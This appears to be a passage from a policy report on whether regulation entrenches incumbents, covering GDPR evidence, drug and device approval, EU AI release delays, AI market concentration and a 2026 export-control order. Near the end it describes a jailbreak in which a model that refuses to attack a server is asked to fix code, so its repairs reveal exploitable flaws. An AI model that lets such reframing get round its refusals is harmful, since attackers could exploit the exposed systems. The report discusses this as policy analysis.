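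This comparison can also mislead. If the law made investors move 10 of their monthly investments to the other region, that region would have had only 110 without the law, and the true fall is 18 per cent. Firms may also react to a law before it takes effect, or ignore it until a regulator fines somebody. And if the law changes how firms behave everywhere, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

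### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-studied case in technology. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. It restricts how firms collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue for serious violations. It applies to firms of any size, including individual app developers, anywhere in the world if they handle the data of people in the EU.

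Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main shop for Android apps, from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. By the end of 2018 the shop had lost about a third of its apps. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47 per cent.

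The apps that left together had only about 3 per cent of the market, so few users missed them. The new apps that were never released may have been a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of all new apps. Janßen and colleagues infer that success is very hard to predict, because developers who could predict it would have given up only on apps that were going to fail. They estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, assuming it caused the whole fall in new apps.

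Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, attribute most of the departures to a clear-out by Google, its first large one in ten years. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that developers had not updated for recent versions of Android. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and about half a million had gone by the end of April. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total in its store fell only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the quarter after enforcement began.

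Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 per cent of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. They conclude that the law affected the whole world, but we would expect the same figures if Google had cleared out old apps everywhere and the law had done nothing. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location, were about twice as likely to leave as apps that didn't. The privacy law could explain this difference, but so could Google's removal of apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which was happening at the same time.

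The fall in new apps is better evidence against the GDPR. By late 2018, the number of new apps per quarter had halved in both Google's and Apple's app stores, and a clear-out by Google can't explain the fall in Apple's. The fall started before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was filling up. The number of new apps on Google Play had not recovered by 2020.

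Developers' own accounts suggest that the law had a real effect. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey did not include developers who had left the business altogether.

The evidence is mixed on whether users got more privacy in return. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions, weighted by use, fell from 57 to 47 per cent, although it had already been falling. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared about a million Android apps from 2017 with another million from 2020 and found no decline in tracking. The median app contained the addresses of 9 tracking companies' servers in 2017 and 11 in 2020.

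### Websites and their suppliers

Few of the apps that left the market competed with large companies, so the app studies provide little evidence about whether incumbents gained. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) addresses that question more directly. Most websites rely on outside suppliers to place advertisements, count visitors or play videos, and many of these suppliers process personal data. Johnson and colleagues scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times during 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

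They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage market share. Ten equal suppliers give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

| | Just before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website, all kinds | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Suppliers per website, advertising | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
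| Concentration, all kinds | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Websites dropped about 15 per cent of their suppliers within a week and mostly kept the biggest ones. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, 99 per cent kept Google's. Google and Facebook account for the entire rise in concentration, since concentration fell slightly among the other suppliers.

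Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group either, but most of the decline came within a few days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have made thousands of websites drop suppliers that week. The cause of the later recovery is less clear. Websites had been adding suppliers for years and may have resumed. They may also have noticed that regulators were not enforcing the law against them, as there were no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The effect lasted longest in advertising, which regulators had criticised most.

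The result only partly fits the entrenchment claim. The two largest suppliers did better than their rivals, and their combined share rose from 9.8 to 10.5 per cent. But the market had shrunk by 15 per cent, so they still ended the week with about 8 per cent less business from these websites. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so the large suppliers could have made up the loss by charging more, but the study has no evidence that they did.

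A study of firms in 61 countries, which Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite, found that firms with a lot of business in the EU lost an average of 8 per cent of their profits after the GDPR. Small technology firms lost more. Big providers of computing services had no significant decline, but in this study, too, the large firms did not clearly gain.

### Investment in start-ups

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. In these deals, investors buy a stake in a young company. According to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26 per cent relative to the United States after enforcement began. The fall was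 30 per cent for companies up to three years old and 31 per cent for those that relied most on data. The effects were larger in the first six months, though some continued for the next six, after which the data end.

Start-ups that depend on data were apparently hurt most. This suggests that the privacy law was a cause, because a general slump in European investment would have hurt start-ups of every kind.

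A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, examined which investors had pulled back. Relative to deals in the United States, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent. Deals led by European investors fell by 13 per cent, but that drop was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, perhaps because local partners understood the law better.

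Jia and colleagues also report that investors shifted towards companies closer to home. If American investors put some of the money they withheld from Europe into American start-ups, the comparison exaggerates the damage, as in the example of the two regions. But the 2021 study found a similar fall when it compared the EU with countries other than the United States, so this shift can hardly explain the whole effect. The evidence that the GDPR made it harder for young European companies to raise money is fairly strong, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and nobody has shown from these data that it lasted.

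### Rules and firm size across industries

Studies that cover many rules at once give a less uniform picture than studies of the GDPR alone. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues counted the official steps needed to start an ordinary company in 85 countries in 1999. Starting one took two procedures and two days in Canada, 21 procedures in the Dominican Republic, and 152 days in Madagascar. Fees and other official costs averaged 47 per cent of a country's annual income per person.

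Djankov and colleagues found that countries requiring more procedures to start a business had more corruption, but not better products, less pollution or stronger competition. They also found that countries with more political freedom regulated entry less, even after adjusting for income. They think officials benefit most from these rules because each permit is a chance to collect a bribe, and they contrast this "tollbooth" view with Stigler's theory, in which the industry benefits.

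Djankov and colleagues compared different countries at one moment, so their study is not a natural experiment. A corrupt government might cause both the paperwork and the poor results. They also left out rules for particular industries, the category that includes AI laws. The tollbooth view still suggests asking how much discretion AI rules give officials over a company's right to operate. A developer that registers in New York only files information, but a power to block a model would give officials an approval they could sell.

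In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic measured how compliance costs vary with firm size. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how much each had to do with regulation, then combined the scores with job and wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014. By their most cautious measure, the average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wage bill on complying with regulation. Including tax compliance and other loosely related tasks raises the figure to 3.33 per cent.

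Mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. If all compliance costs were fixed, the smallest firms would. Firms with about 500 employees spend a share 47 per cent higher than the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than the largest, which implies that the largest firms spend a share about 25 per cent higher than the smallest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions that small firms lose as they grow, and the later fall to economies of scale, since a large firm can employ specialists. They found no sign that inspectors treated firms differently according to size. A 2024 Fortune article with the same figures says that exemptions make entry easier but leave "a big hill to climb" for a firm that wants to expand.

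This is good evidence against the assumption that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most. It is weaker evidence about entry, because Trebbi and colleagues studied the wage bills of existing firms, which exclude companies that a rule kept from starting. They also did not separately measure the cost of setting up a compliance system, and they left out payments to outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms may rely on more.

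### Approval of drugs and medical devices

The strongest support for the entrenchment claim comes from medicine, where a company has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and works before selling it. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) estimated how FDA rules affected drug companies of different sizes. Research was becoming less productive in many places, so he used the trend in Britain to estimate what would have happened to American companies without the FDA's requirements. Smaller American companies suffered devastating losses in research productivity. The largest apparently gained, because weaker competition raised their sales more than enough to offset a moderate loss in their own productivity.

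This is what the five-firm model predicts when a costly rule removes rivals. But Britain also regulated drugs, so the comparison shows only the effect of the differences between the two systems. Thomas also measured effects on companies but not on patients, whom regulation may have protected from harmful drugs.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the opposite change, deregulation. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, regulates the riskiest most heavily, and sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class. Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved with those it had not. After deregulation, more companies entered the market and medical procedures became cheaper. Innovation also increased, especially among smaller and less experienced firms.

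Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discuss an earlier version of the study, report that when the FDA moved a type of device from the highest class to the middle one, the number of new devices per year rose by 2.3 from a base of 0.5. About 30 per cent of the new devices came from new entrants, so established firms responded too.

Rogers finds that severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase after deregulation. They decreased for mature technologies and where companies faced more legal liability. This supports Sacks and Zuckerberg's preference for liability, but Fiedler called the safety results in the earlier version mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA also chooses which devices to deregulate, presumably those it has come to regard as safe. In slides on the research, Rogers himself describes approval before sale as compelling for radical, high-risk technologies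 and less clearly useful for established ones.

### Rules that help newcomers

Other rules have made entry easier, usually by helping customers switch away from an incumbent. Until May 1993, an American business that changed the supplier of its toll-free number had to give up the number, which it might have printed in every advertisement. A new system then let businesses keep their numbers. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T, the dominant supplier, reduced its margins on contracts that included toll-free service as the change approached, so even customers who stayed got a better price.

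Rules on interoperability, which make one company's product work with another's, can have a similar effect. In 1968 American regulators told AT&T to let customers connect other companies' equipment to its telephone network, and independent makers of answering machines and modems later emerged. In Britain, the competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other companies from 2018. The banks paid for the systems, which newcomers could use to offer budgeting tools or loans. Tania Babina and colleagues compared many countries and found that investment in financial start-ups rose after governments adopted such policies, known as open banking. But governments may be more likely to adopt open banking where these start-ups are already doing well, which would make the policy's effect look larger than it is.

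The GDPR created some business for newcomers. The share of websites using suppliers of privacy-compliance tools more than doubled in 2018, though it remained tiny. Vinals Musquera and Brennen also cite research linking some privacy rules to small gains in consumer trust. These gains are too small to make up for losing a quarter of venture deals, but a safety certificate might be worth more where customers have greater doubts about the product.

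None of the frontier laws and proposals compared earlier includes a portability rule, which could require a large developer to let business customers take their instructions, test results and training examples to another supplier. Such a rule would do little to prevent a catastrophe, but a legislature worried about entrenchment could pass it alongside a safety law.

### Whether the results carry over to frontier AI

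The GDPR and the state frontier laws differ most in whom they cover. The GDPR applied to millions of firms, most of them tiny, whereas the frontier laws reserve their expensive duties for a few large developers. The European rules on high-risk uses of AI are much closer to the GDPR because they also cover firms of every size. The venture capital studies therefore support a reasonable argument against those European rules, but a poor one against SB 53.

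Companies exempt from a regulation could still lose customers because of it. Websites chose to drop small suppliers, perhaps because a famous supplier seemed legally safer. If the law requires Anthropic and OpenAI to have annual audits, a bank may come to expect one from every developer it buys from. A small developer would then have to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require, or lose the sale.

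The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which firms needed to earn money. Advertising brought in over two-thirds of app revenue, and advertisers pay more when they know who sees their ads. In the German survey, 38 per cent of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A safety test adds a cost, which The Future Society's estimate suggests is small for a frontier model, but it doesn't take away anything the developer sells. A testing rule should therefore affect entry much less than the GDPR did, as long as the test doesn't delay the release.

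Rules on pacing are different because they would restrict an input that AI developers need. If each company could use at most 15 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, a challenger with a tenth of the leader's chips could not narrow the gap by devoting nearly all of them to research. Applying the same cap to both companies would therefore preserve the leader's advantage.

The studies of drugs and devices are relevant to proposals that would let a government stop a model's release, such as the licences Altman suggested in 2023 and the blocking power Amodei wants now. They have little to do with laws that only require a company to publish its safety framework and report incidents. Even for licences, the comparison with drugs may exaggerate the burden, because trials of a new drug take years and account for much of the cost of developing it. But a short delay could hurt an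 AI company more than a drug company, because a drug's patent lasts for years after approval, while a rival can overtake an AI model within months.

The device study shows that regulators can help newcomers by relaxing the rules for products whose risks they already understand. This supports raising a compute threshold once models of a given size have proved harmless, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. But it doesn't justify skipping tests for a model more capable than any before it, because such a model has no safety record.

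The small number of frontier AI companies is a further difficulty. Google Play received about 200,000 new apps a quarter before the GDPR, enough for researchers to detect a change in the average, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a rule deterred one serious challenger, that might matter more to competition than the loss of 100,000 apps, but no statistical test could distinguish it from an ordinary business failure.

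These studies also measure costs far better than benefits. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR may have improved privacy in ways that users don't notice, and Trebbi and colleagues leave benefits out of their analysis. The gap is even wider for frontier AI, because the main benefit of a safety law would be the absence of a catastrophe.

Within a few years, researchers may be able to test whether developers find AI laws burdensome by checking for a cluster of models just below the legal thresholds. European labour rules that apply above a certain firm size have produced a similar cluster of firms just below the limit. If the AI rules are burdensome, an unusual number of models should be trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe or 10²⁶ in the United States. The test would require developers to disclose how much computation they used, which many don't. The European threshold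 would give the clearer answer, because it has no revenue test and many more companies can afford to reach it.

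## Market observation: competition in AI under the rules in force

It is too early to look for models trained to stay just below a legal threshold. But regulation is already delaying some models' release in Europe and keeping others out.

### Late releases in Europe

The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, in which the research centre GovAI studied 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It counts the releases that reached the EU or Britain later than the United States, or not at all. The four companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of their releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, a total of 68 cases when the two places are counted separately.

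GovAI judged from public sources that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases (82 per cent). It attributed nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. If the 82 per cent share also holds for the EU alone, regulation delayed or blocked about 9 per cent of releases there.

GovAI calls these judgements tentative. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, and public sources often include the company's own explanation. Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, had the highest rate of the four, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain. But the main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so it may have had more of that data to train on.

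Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because the rules became clearer, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. This fits evidence from other industries that uncertainty about rules discourages investment.

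GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study also leaves out other companies. According to thezvi, in *AI #173*, Apple will not bring its new Siri to Europe because the Digital Markets Act would make it give rival AI agents the same access to users' data. That law applies only to very large platforms and is meant to help their competitors, but in this case it also left European customers without a product.

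*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that the rules are "stalling AI adoption", but the GovAI study it covers counted releases and did not measure adoption. Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available. Britain had no such delays, and the EU had one, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Software developers there could use the model from the first day.

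All four companies are large, so their delays gave European developers such as Mistral a little more time without competition from them. But a start-up in Berlin that builds on an American model is at a disadvantage to one in Boston that gets the model first. GovAI's figures can't show which effect on competition is larger.

### California since January 2026

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether SB 53 has changed entry, investment or where AI companies locate. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Nine months later, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) still described California as at the beginning of implementation, with choices to make about which companies the policy should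 cover. They expect the law to produce evidence about the dangers of AI, but that evidence would not show whether the law deterred start-ups.

The market became more concentrated in the law's first year. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates how much businesses spend on AI models through APIs, which let their own software use a model. According to its *2026* (2026), the three largest suppliers' shares of this spending changed as follows.

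| Share of business spending on model APIs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

These three shares alone contribute 2,770 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 2025 and 4,067 in 2026. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

Blaming SB 53 for the rise would be a mistake. The company that lost the most was Google, which can afford the law's paperwork as easily as Anthropic can. Menlo Ventures attributes the year's growth to AI agents, especially for coding, which took off after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before the law took effect. Investors also kept funding challengers. DeepSeek raised $7.5 billion in June at a valuation of $50 billion, according to thezvi, though a Chinese company's success is weak evidence about whether SB 53 deterred anyone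 from founding an AI company in California.

To measure the law's effect, researchers would need a list, starting several years before 2026, of every developer that had trained a model near or above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the date, the amount of computation and the company's location. They would also need to know how much money developers below the threshold had raised, and whether large customers had begun demanding safety reports that the law doesn't require of small suppliers. Comparing California with other states would not be enough, because a developer that moved to Texas would probably still have to comply if it sold its models in California. Laws in New York and Illinois will complicate the comparison further from January.

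A forecast made without the law in mind could serve as a rough baseline. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. That range is so wide that the total could still fall within it even if a law prevented half of the models.

Europe will soon be able to test the approach David Sacks prefers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that from 9 December the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove the maker was careless. But the AI Act applies in the same countries, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the two laws.

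### Barriers that exist without regulation

A company needs an enormous amount of money to compete at the frontier, even before it deals with a regulator. Menlo Ventures estimates that by September businesses were spending $177 billion a year on using AI, or $1.70 for every dollar that went into developing models. That implies about $104 billion a year for development.

Chips and data centres account for most of the spending. Anthropic has at least $518 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the figures at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, so the two sources evidently count different things. Even $518 billion is more than six times Anthropic's annual revenue at its November rate of $81 billion. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture, the most expensive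 safety evaluation so far, would cost about 0.2 per cent of that $518 billion.

A challenger can start selling a model without matching those commitments, because it can rent chips, as Anthropic does. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* reports that Anthropic's largest supplier of computing power is its competitor SpaceXAI. Renting lets anyone with enough money enter the market, but it may leave a newcomer dependent on a rival that could raise the price or keep the chips for itself.

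Skilled researchers are expensive too. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. But experienced researchers can start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, so talent protects an incumbent less reliably than a data centre does.

The cost of switching models is a further barrier to newcomers. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a model and a newcomer offers an equally good one for $800,000. If rewriting its instructions and tests for the new model would cost $500,000, the company saves money only if it stays with the newcomer for more than two and a half years, and a better model may appear within months.

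*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of lock-in. In the paper's model, a developer sells a business access to its AI. The business adapts the AI for its own customers and gets better at this with experience. A rival developer arrives later. The more of the business's experience is specific to the first developer's AI, the harder it is for the rival to win the business over. The first developer may therefore charge little early on so that the business builds up that experience.

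Forcing the incumbent to be completely open can backfire. Openness makes the rival's model easier to adopt, so the incumbent may stop trying to keep the customer and charge a high price before the customer leaves. The customer then invests less in adapting the model, which can leave everyone worse off. Xu and colleagues find that this problem can disappear if customers can take their experience to another developer. This strengthens the case for requiring portability rather than just more disclosure.

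### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly

In his September post, Sacks told the two companies that they had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by market share, revenue growth and model capability. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) repeats the claim, then calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. Both can be true, because two companies can dominate a market and still compete hard for it.

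| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Another competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on model APIs, 2026 | 55% | 31% | Google, 9% |
| Share of businesses on Ramp that pay the company, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | SpaceXAI, 6.3% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | About $10 billion | Not separately available |
| Rating by people comparing answers, reported in May 2026 | 1,503 | 1,481 | xAI, 1,495 |

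Sacks is right about market share in sales to businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86 per cent of API spending by Menlo's estimate. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the payment records of Ramp, which provides company credit cards, show an even higher combined share. The German stock-market article *Anthropic Aktie* reports that in the week to 15 November, 58.7 per cent of the spending on AI usage that Ramp tracked went to Anthropic and 37.2 per cent to OpenAI. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, so they aren't typical of American business.

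The duopoly looks weaker in the AI market as a whole. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue at an annual rate of about $100 billion in August, out of nearly $200 billion for all generative AI. Much of the rest goes to companies that build products on top of models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown fast, with combined revenue rising 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* gives the quarterly figures in the table, but the two companies count sales differently. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, which reproduces an Economist article, reports that Anthropic includes everything customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out the partners' share. Growth has slowed. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports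 that its customers' spending on usage rose only 0.5 per cent at Anthropic and 2.1 per cent at OpenAI in October. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent that month.

Whether Sacks's claim about capability holds depends on the test. Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) reports ratings from Stanford University's AI Index, in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were almost level, with 22 points between the highest and lowest of them. By the standard formula for such ratings, a gap of that size means people prefer the stronger model's answer 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, 79 points behind Anthropic, would win about 39 per cent of comparisons with it.

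But businesses increasingly pay for agents that finish long tasks, which these comparisons hardly test. In June, thezvi reported on an index with more agentic tasks, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's best available models had a substantial lead over all other companies' models. Google has since claimed that one of its Gemini 4 models ranks first among coding agents.

The leaders' positions have not been secure either. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that one business in 25 paid for Anthropic in January 2025 and about one in five did a year later. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Many customers also pay both companies, which makes it easy for them to leave either one. In October, 56.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid for some AI, and the shares in the table imply that at least 28.6 per cent,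 or about half of those buyers, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ramp also estimates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the two companies' revenue. A challenger could therefore take a large part of the market by winning fairly few accounts. This may be why prices are falling. The average price of a given amount of AI output fell 21 per cent in a month, though possibly in part because customers moved to cheaper models. OpenAI has been discounting to win business from Anthropic, according to Minval Politika.

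Sacks is therefore right that two companies lead the most profitable part of the market, but they haven't been able to stop competing on price. They reached that position without the approval process or antitrust waiver that he opposes, though those measures could still help them keep it.

### Open-weight models as competition

A closed developer can charge more than the cost of running its model only while the model is better than what customers can download. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is therefore a rough measure of competitive pressure. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the lag at about three months on 3 December, using general benchmark scores. The best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American one was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months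 in cybersecurity.

A three-month lag suggests strong competitive pressure, but customers have been slow to switch. Menlo Ventures found that open models accounted for 19 per cent of business usage in 2026, up from 11 per cent, but only 4 per cent of spending. On those figures, a unit of usage cost less than a fifth as much on an open model as on a closed one. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that demand for cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

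One reason may be that benchmark scores don't measure much of what businesses buy. A bank may also want technical support, a contract that makes the supplier responsible for failures, and assurance about where its data go. It may have spent a year learning to use Claude. An open model can also be further behind the leaders on the bank's own work than on a benchmark.

The lag covers only publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept stronger models for their own research, so rivals are further behind in what they could build next. A lag measured in months also does not reflect changes in the speed of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. If the whole frontier has sped up that much, a three-month lag is now twice as large a gap in capability as before.

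The lag could also grow if the supply of open models shrank. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, which it introduced in April 2026. Xu and colleagues count these decisions among the signs that openness is a commercial choice. Some open developers may also train their models on the answers of closed models, in which case they would slow down if the leaders did.

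This affects Sacks's advice to slow down unilaterally. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped improving the models they sell, open-weight developers might match those models on general benchmarks within about three months. Sacks was writing about their unreleased models, which the companies could hold back for longer before anyone caught up.

The same figures give the leaders both a commercial and a safety reason to worry about open models. A rival that gives away a model nearly as good as theirs hurts their sales. And if open models are only six or seven months behind in hacking, criminals will soon be able to use whatever capabilities Anthropic withholds today, and nobody will be able to switch those models off. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and observed that closed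 developers would benefit from closer scrutiny of them. A coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations replied that month that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in.

### What founders complain about

On 3 June 2026 Axios held a roundtable for start-up founders in New York, sponsored by the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for small technology companies. Several speakers said that different rules in 50 states could put a small team out of business. Josh Schwartz, who runs Phaselaw, said it was nearly impossible for an organisation to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. A national standard for frontier AI would not remove this burden, because privacy laws apply to companies that never train a large model.

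Mehdi Jamei, a co-founder of Veris AI, was worried that large companies would get new models first, and said start-ups should have access before the public does. Some companies already had early access to models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber. GovAI adds a third example, GPT Rosalind.

Early access to a model could help an incumbent more than an expensive audit would. If a large security company gets a model that finds software flaws three months before its smaller competitors, it can sell the results while they wait. The developer may have a good reason to limit access, since every extra user makes a leak more likely. The developer could reduce the harm to competition by reserving places for small companies that meet the same security standard, instead of choosing partners by size or reputation.

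According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order provides for government officials to see certain models before any other "trusted partner" does. Developers take part voluntarily, but the threshold for which models qualify is classified. A start-up therefore can't tell whether its own model will qualify, or how long it will have to wait for access to another company's.

### The export-control order of June 2026

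Ten days after publishing that executive order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, the administration used export controls against the company. These controls usually stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. RUSI reports that the government relied on its power over emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

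The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to officials. According to thezvi, whose account is sympathetic to Anthropic, officials telephoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model, and they thought he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough. The jailbreak was to ask Fable to fix a piece of code. Fable would refuse to attack a server, but someone could work out the flaws from its repairs and then exploit them.

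In the demonstration, Fable found weaknesses that Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find easily, yet both stayed on sale. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic couldn't fix it without making the model much worse at programming, because repairing a flaw takes the same skill as finding it. The officials may have known of dangers they didn't disclose, but their stated reason also applied to GPT-5.5.

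Anthropic had published its proposals for federal regulation the week before the order. Its framework would have let an agency restrict a dangerous model after evaluating it against published criteria. The order instead came at 5.23 on a Friday afternoon, under a law that Congress had not written for chatbots. It took Anthropic's best product off the market and left a competitor's on sale, which is hard to explain if Anthropic controls its regulators. The order also shows a risk of the blocking power that Amodei wants. Officials who can use such a power against Anthropic in June could later use it against one of its challengers, perhaps at Anthropic's urging.

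A small challenger would find it much harder to survive. Anthropic sent staff to Washington for a meeting the following Monday and could still sell Opus 4.8. Its revenue for the next quarter was about $17 billion, and by October businesses were paying for Fable models again. A start-up with one model and a few months' cash might have run out of money before officials agreed to meet with it.
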